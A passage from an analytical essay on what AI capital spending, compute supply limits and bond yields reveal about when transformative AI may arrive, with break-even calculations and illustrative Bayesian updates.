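Money can only buy computing that suppliers can deliver. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cites press reports that the company was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies. By May 2026 the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI. A laboratory renting the same chips at the higher price would get about 23% less computing for each dollar, so in a shortage some of the increase in spending pays for higher prices.

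Electricity and construction add delays. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Wang and Chen cite an International Energy Agency projection that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, nearly double the 485 used in 2025. If that projection reflects what grids can supply, the Goldman Sachs path would be much easier to power than a tripling of computing every year, although newer chips do more with each unit of power.

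Better software offsets some of this. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so companies got about 1.8 times as much agent work out of each unit of computing. Even so, Epoch AI estimated in June that demand was growing much faster than supply. Laboratories that must serve more users from a limited stock of chips have fewer left for research, so a shortage could slow progress in capability while revenue is still rising.

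#### Progress at Google DeepMind was steady

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not accelerated significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index kept rising at a constant rate.

This is weak evidence against spending as an input. According to the same report, one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing and organisational investment. The scaling laws also predict a constant rate when computing grows by the same factor each year.

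The report matters more for a different claim, that AI research done by AI will make each dollar buy more progress than the last. In the formula, this would raise the third term above 3. As of October, DeepMind had not seen this happen. In late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's contribution to building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI's help has so far only made up for the problems getting harder.

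### A faster pace does not give a date

The formula for effective compute gives a speed, but an arrival date also depends on the distance left.

Suppose a capability needs a thousand times the effective compute of today's best models. At the frontier growth rate of 15.6 times a year, companies would reach that level in about two and a half years, or a little over four and a half if spending stopped growing tomorrow. If the capability needs a million times as much, the waits double to about five years and just over nine. Misjudging the compute required by a factor of a thousand therefore shifts the date by about as much as ending all growth in spending. Nobody has a good way to choose between the two figures, and it is possible that neither would be enough without a new method.

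Apollo's engineers could calculate what a Moon landing required, but nobody can do the same for general intelligence. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next word, and researchers test the trained model to find out what else it can do.

Extrapolating from measured capability avoids some of this difficulty, because the measures already cover tasks that people care about. But forecasters have to choose a shape for the curve, and the data are seldom enough to show which is right. The Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. If it gains the same number of points in the next 13 months, it will reach about 80% in December 2027. If instead the odds of success grow by the same factor again, it will reach about 95%. The last few per cent of projects could also be much harder than the rest and take years. Forecasters can at least check these predictions against new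 scores as companies publish them.

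## What does AI spending reveal about when investors expect transformative AI?

AI spending is weak evidence of when investors expect transformative AI. The companies building AI data centres are betting that demand for AI will grow several times over within a few years, but they could make that bet without expecting transformative AI. Bond prices don't give a clear forecast either. AI spending is even weaker evidence for someone who already follows how capable the models are.

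### RAND's "market weight signal"

In a RAND study, Sarma and colleagues set out the case for treating AI spending as a forecast, which they call the "market weight signal". When they wrote, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were putting more than $300 billion a year into AI infrastructure. The companies would lose much of this money if they were wrong about what AI will be able to do, so they have a reason to judge carefully. They compare this spending with the 1980s boom in expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules. The most ambitious project of that boom was Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense in a form that a computer could use. It received about $500 million over a decade, and the four companies were spending about 600 times that amount every year.

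This comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets a whole industry's annual spending against one project's budget. The lowest estimates for the entire AI industry in the late 1980s are about $1 billion a year. If the true figure was $2 billion, that was roughly 0.04% of US GDP at the time, whereas $300 billion was about 1% in 2025. By that measure, the current boom is about 25 times as large as the 1980s boom.

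RAND's point still holds after the correction, since no earlier AI boom came close to this one. But booms in other industries have come close. Wachter and Wachter put American telecommunications investment at about 1.5% of the economy at its late-1990s peak, compared with 1.2% for the five largest AI spenders in 2025 and a forecast of 2.4% for 2026. Telecoms companies and their lenders also had a lot of money at stake, yet the companies laid far more fibre than their customers needed at the time.

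Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that the signal is partly circular. The firms that invest the most often make the boldest claims about timelines, so their claims and budgets may reflect the same opinion. Contracts between the companies add to the problem. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on computing capacity that Amazon has promised to OpenAI and Anthropic. To build that capacity, Amazon only has to believe that these customers will pay. Their ability to pay depends partly on their own investors, so one group's optimism about AI can influence a start-up's forecast, then its fund-raising and then Amazon's budget.

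Firms may also spend because they fear falling behind. Suppose a company worth $4 trillion would lose half its value if a rival reached AGI first. If it thought this had a 10% chance of happening, it would be worth spending up to $200 billion to remove the risk. A company that saw a 40% chance of losing $500 billion would be willing to spend the same amount. An outsider who sees only the spending can't tell how likely either company thinks the loss is.

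RAND's remaining caveat is that a few very large companies control most of the money and have few other investments that look as attractive. Part of the spending may therefore reflect their large cash holdings and limited alternatives.

### What does the spending have to earn?

A break-even calculation gives a rough idea of what investors must believe. The four companies expect to spend about $730 billion on capital projects in 2026. Suppose that all of it pays for AI equipment, that they write the equipment off over five years, and that they want a return of 10% a year on the original sum:

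**earnings needed each year = $730 billion ÷ 5 + 10% × $730 billion = $219 billion**

These are earnings after running costs such as electricity and staff, but before the write-off and the return. If running costs are half of revenue, the companies need about $440 billion of revenue a year. A stricter calculation, which applies the return only to money the companies have not yet recovered, lowers the figure to about $385 billion.

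The result depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. The table gives the revenue needed each year at the same 50% margin.

| Useful life | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $633 billion | $706 billion |
| 4 years | $511 billion | $584 billion |
| 5 years | $438 billion | $511 billion |
| 6 years | $389 billion | $462 billion |

Wachter and Wachter assume a four-year life and a 15% return, which gives $584 billion. But buildings last much longer than chips. If 35% of the money went into buildings that last 20 years and the rest into five-year equipment, the companies would need about $360 billion at a 10% return. Some of the $730 billion also pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, which further reduces the amount needed.

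AI revenue is well below any of these figures, but it is growing fast. OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose nearly 50% in the third quarter of 2026 to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the same quarter, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, the two companies together would take in about $108 billion a year, a quarter of what the five-year calculation requires. If their sales doubled in each of the next two years, they would nearly reach that amount by themselves.

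AI companies' sales may not keep growing as fast as they have. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales were running at the same pace at the end of November as two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's adjusted losses have also grown. The losses matter because OpenAI pays for some of its computing with investors' money, and a cloud company can meet its revenue target for a while on such payments even if AI users aren't paying enough to cover the cost.

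The $108 billion leaves out other income, such as Google's and Microsoft's sales of their own AI products and any extra advertising Meta sells because AI chooses its posts better. But adding all of the cloud companies' AI revenue would count some money twice, because that revenue includes what OpenAI and Anthropic pay them. Lux Research made a similar mistake when it counted a nanoparticle again at each stage of manufacturing.

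The calculation also covers only one year's equipment. If the companies spent $730 billion every year, they would eventually be paying for five years' equipment at once. They would then need $1.9 trillion to $2.2 trillion of revenue a year, depending on how the return is calculated, which is 18 to 20 times the current combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Does only AGI justify the spending?

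The investor David Cahn argued in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025) that "nothing short of AGI" could justify the investments that companies were then proposing for the coming decade, such as data centres that would use 100 or even 250 gigawatts of electricity. He largely exempted Microsoft and Amazon, which seemed to him to be building for customers who would adopt existing kinds of AI. He thought Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, were betting everything.

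Cahn did not conclude that AGI was near. He thought that spending was rising while leading researchers were becoming less confident, which widened the gap between the probability of AGI implied by the data centres and the probability scientists would give. He also thought the rush could delay AGI, because high salaries were drawing students out of doctoral programmes and most of the money was backing a single approach. One of his premises was that progress had tapered off, but scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen steeply since then.

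Whether Cahn was right that only AGI could pay for the plans depends on their cost. Wachter and Wachter use $12.5 billion per gigawatt but cite another estimate as high as $40 billion. With the same five-year life, 10% return and 50% margin, 100 gigawatts at the lower price would require about $750 billion of revenue a year, while 250 gigawatts at the higher price would require $6 trillion. Ordinary software might earn $750 billion, but $6 trillion is more than a tenth of what the world pays in wages, so AI would have to do a substantial part of the world's work to earn it.

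A reader of Cahn's essay replied that AI could create enough value without being AGI. The reader put the world's output at $110 trillion a year and its wage bill at $55 trillion, then assumed that AI agents would cut wage costs by 1% and raise output once by 3%. Together, these gains would be worth about $3.9 trillion a year. AI companies could plausibly capture the 11% of that needed to earn $440 billion, but they would have to capture more than half to earn $2.2 trillion.

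The reader chose those percentages for illustration. The economist Daron Acemoglu has estimated that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. Applied to the whole world, that is worth about $770 billion a year, and AI companies would have to capture 57% of it to reach $440 billion. They probably wouldn't, since competition usually leaves most of the benefit of a new technology with its customers. So if Acemoglu is right, even the spending of 2026 is probably a mistake.

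Wachter and Wachter approach the question from the opposite direction, starting from the spending and working back to the 2.7-fold jump in productivity that would justify it. They assume that the five biggest spenders had $620 billion of equipment in 2022 and add up their actual and expected spending for 2024 to 2027, which comes to $2,452 billion. Since a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the jump in productivity is:

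**(2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7**

Almost half of the $2,452 billion is an estimate for 2027, a year for which none of the companies had given formal guidance. Without that year, the same method gives a jump of about 2.0. The jump also varies between companies, from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, if each is investing only for itself. Part of the gap arises because Oracle started small, but numbers so far apart are hard to explain by a single shared forecast.

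Neither figure requires AGI. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, the only jump is the one managers think has already happened, and it adds about 5 percentage points to economic growth between now and 2030. Their more dramatic scenarios, one of which they call the singularity, depend on further jumps in 2029 and 2030. They gave each of those jumps a 50% chance because that is the most uncertain value, not because of the companies' budgets. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* recommends treating the dramatic scenarios as extreme cases, not central forecasts.

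Ordinary demand could therefore pay for the equipment bought in 2026 if AI revenue keeps growing quickly for about two more years. It would have trouble supporting that level of spending indefinitely unless AI took over a good deal of paid work, though that could still be well under half of all paid work.

### Do bond markets expect transformative AI?

Data centres can pay off in many ways, so some economists have looked for a cleaner signal in the bond market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high. They developed the argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). In its simplest form it rests on a standard relation:

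**real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × growth in consumption**

Here θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer in future would rather borrow now than save, and people who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. Either way, borrowers must offer higher interest rates to attract lenders.

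Suppose that impatience is 1%, θ is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year. The interest rate is then 3%. It would rise to 11% if people came to expect growth of 10% a year, or if they expected an 8% yearly risk of extinction with growth still at 2%. In 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and Chow and his colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. Wachter and Wachter put the 30-year real yield at 2.7% in May 2026, close to the 3% in the example's ordinary case and far below 11%.

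Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how bond yields moved around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. US Treasury yields fell around these releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was statistically significant only for releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

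If the relation above is right, the fall in yields would mean that investors responded to better AI by expecting less from it. In a simple model, Andrews and Farboodi found that the average fall matched a drop of about 0.05 percentage points in expected yearly consumption growth. It also matched a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty.

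The statistics are also fragile, although Andrews and Farboodi tested them in many ways. The period had about 780 trading days, and the 30 six-week windows add up to 900, so the windows overlap and leave few ordinary days for comparison.

Good news about AI could also lower yields by making US government debt safer. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises the government's tax revenue much more than its spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. If markets took this fully into account, yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points.

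Interest rates also depend on who receives the gains from AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected to the original argument because economic growth isn't one thing. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has since built a model in which AI makes the owners of risky assets richer while the households that buy safe bonds expect to consume less. In the results that Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year and the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, a follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell when companies released models whose weights they kept private and rose when they released models that anyone could download. This finding fits an explanation based on who gets the gains better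 than one based on total growth.

Another objection is that investors who expect transformative AI soon have no good way to profit from that belief in the bond market. They could bet that interest rates will rise, but the bet pays off only if other people agree early enough for the winnings to matter. After transformative AI arrives, the winners may be dead, or so rich that the money makes no difference. A few well-informed people also can't move rates by saving less, because the world saves roughly $30 trillion a year and even a billionaire's change of habits would have a negligible effect. On this view, long-term rates mostly reflect the expectations of tens of millions of ordinary savers, few of whom have a view on AI timelines.

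This objection applies more to bonds than to shares. An investor who expected AI to improve quickly could have bought shares in chipmakers and become rich without waiting for AGI. But those shares rise when chipmakers sell more chips, whatever the buyers use them for, so rising share prices are ambiguous in the same way as the spending itself.

Yields also move for reasons unrelated to expectations about AI. A Reuters columnist suggested in 2026 that long-term yields might finally be rising because of companies' AI spending plans, though oil prices and inflation had contributed. Heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise interest rates even if the data centres never produce transformative AI. Tax and tariff policy also affect rates, and Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe a continuing debate among Federal Reserve officials over how AI affects them. Current bond yields are consistent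 with almost any timeline for transformative AI.

### What insiders know

Before researchers could test AI on realistic work, spending might have been one of the better clues to how good it was. Now a forecaster can look up test results, such as how long a task the latest model can complete or how many freelance projects it can finish. Investors saw the same results before deciding what to spend, so a forecaster who adds spending as separate evidence counts much of the same evidence twice.

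Spending can still provide extra information, because insiders know about models their companies haven't released. Some of this knowledge probably reaches markets early. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields began to move before the release dates, and they note that outside experts had access to some of the models beforehand.

But capital expenditure reveals such knowledge only after a delay. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the money spent in 2026 reflects what executives knew in 2024 or 2025, most of which is now public. Changes in spending plans are more informative. Between January and July the four companies raised their forecasts for 2026 by roughly $80 billion, according to figures Fitzgerald compiled. Good results from unreleased models could have caused that increase, but so could more customers or higher chip prices.

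How companies divide their computing between customers and experiments might be a better sign. If a lab's private results convinced it that AI would soon do most of its research, it might move chips from paying customers to experiments, even if that reduced revenue. Outsiders would struggle to see this in time, because the available estimates of that division are rough and mostly cover past years.

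Forecasters should also avoid counting spending twice. A forecast that predicts AI progress by extending the growth in effective compute already uses spending as an input, so they should raise it further only for what the spending reveals beyond that.

### How far should the spending move a forecast?

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, before considering the spending. How much the spending should change that estimate depends on how likely companies would be to spend this much if transformative AI were further away. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

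| Assumption about the spending | Chance of it if transformative AI is within ten years | Chance of it if not | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demand and rivalry explain most of it | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Companies would rarely spend this much without expecting transformative AI | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 53% |

The ratio of 1.5 would be reasonable if companies could expect to recover their money from better versions of today's products, or if fear of rivals would make them spend anyway. Growing AI revenue and the contracts between cloud companies and AI labs support this view, as does the telecoms boom, when companies invested on a similar scale relative to the economy without expecting anything like AGI.

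To justify a ratio of 4.5, a forecaster would need good evidence that the equipment could not pay for itself without transformative AI. It would also help to know that the companies had decided separately, using private results that pointed to an early date. The break-even figures would provide some support for this ratio if companies spent trillions of dollars a year for many years, but they provide little based on the spending so far.

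The evidence fits the first row better. Even a ratio of 1.5 may be too high for someone who has already taken the test scores into account, because those scores explain part of the spending. The result also depends on the forecaster's starting probability. A forecaster who began at 50% would move to 60% with the smaller ratio and to 82% with the larger.

### What would a crash show?

A forecaster who becomes more confident because companies are spending heavily must become less confident if they stop. Suppose the chance of a crash in AI spending within three years is 20% if transformative AI is less than ten years away and 40% otherwise. A crash would then have a likelihood ratio of one-half and would lower a 20% forecast of transformative AI within ten years to 11%. Three years without a crash would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.3, and would raise the forecast to 25%.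 A crash changes the forecast more because it is the less likely outcome in this example.

The cause of the crash would matter more than its size. It would be evidence against short timelines if it began because larger training budgets no longer produced better models. A crash caused by higher interest rates, cautious lenders or a war that interrupted the supply of chips would reveal little about how close the technology was. Revenue could also disappoint while the models kept improving. OpenAI's sales stopped growing for two months in the autumn of 2026, soon after it had released the highest-scoring model on Epoch AI's index.

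The effect of a spending cut would also depend on who made it. Wang and Chen argue that the signs of a bubble are strongest in highly valued private AI laboratories, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, while the largest infrastructure companies have substantial revenue. Google could continue to train frontier models from its own profits even if many start-ups failed. Laboratories that lose money and depend on outside investors would have to cut back sooner.

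A crash would also slow progress directly, depending on how much it cut research budgets. If frontier laboratories halved their training budgets for a year while chips and algorithms kept improving at their recent rates, effective compute would grow about 2.2 times that year instead of 15.6 times. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too. But companies would keep the chips they already had, and failing data-centre firms might rent out theirs cheaply, as the owners of unused fibre did after the dot-com crash. A forecaster could judge the damage by checking whether scores on tests such as the Remote Labor Index kept rising after the cuts.
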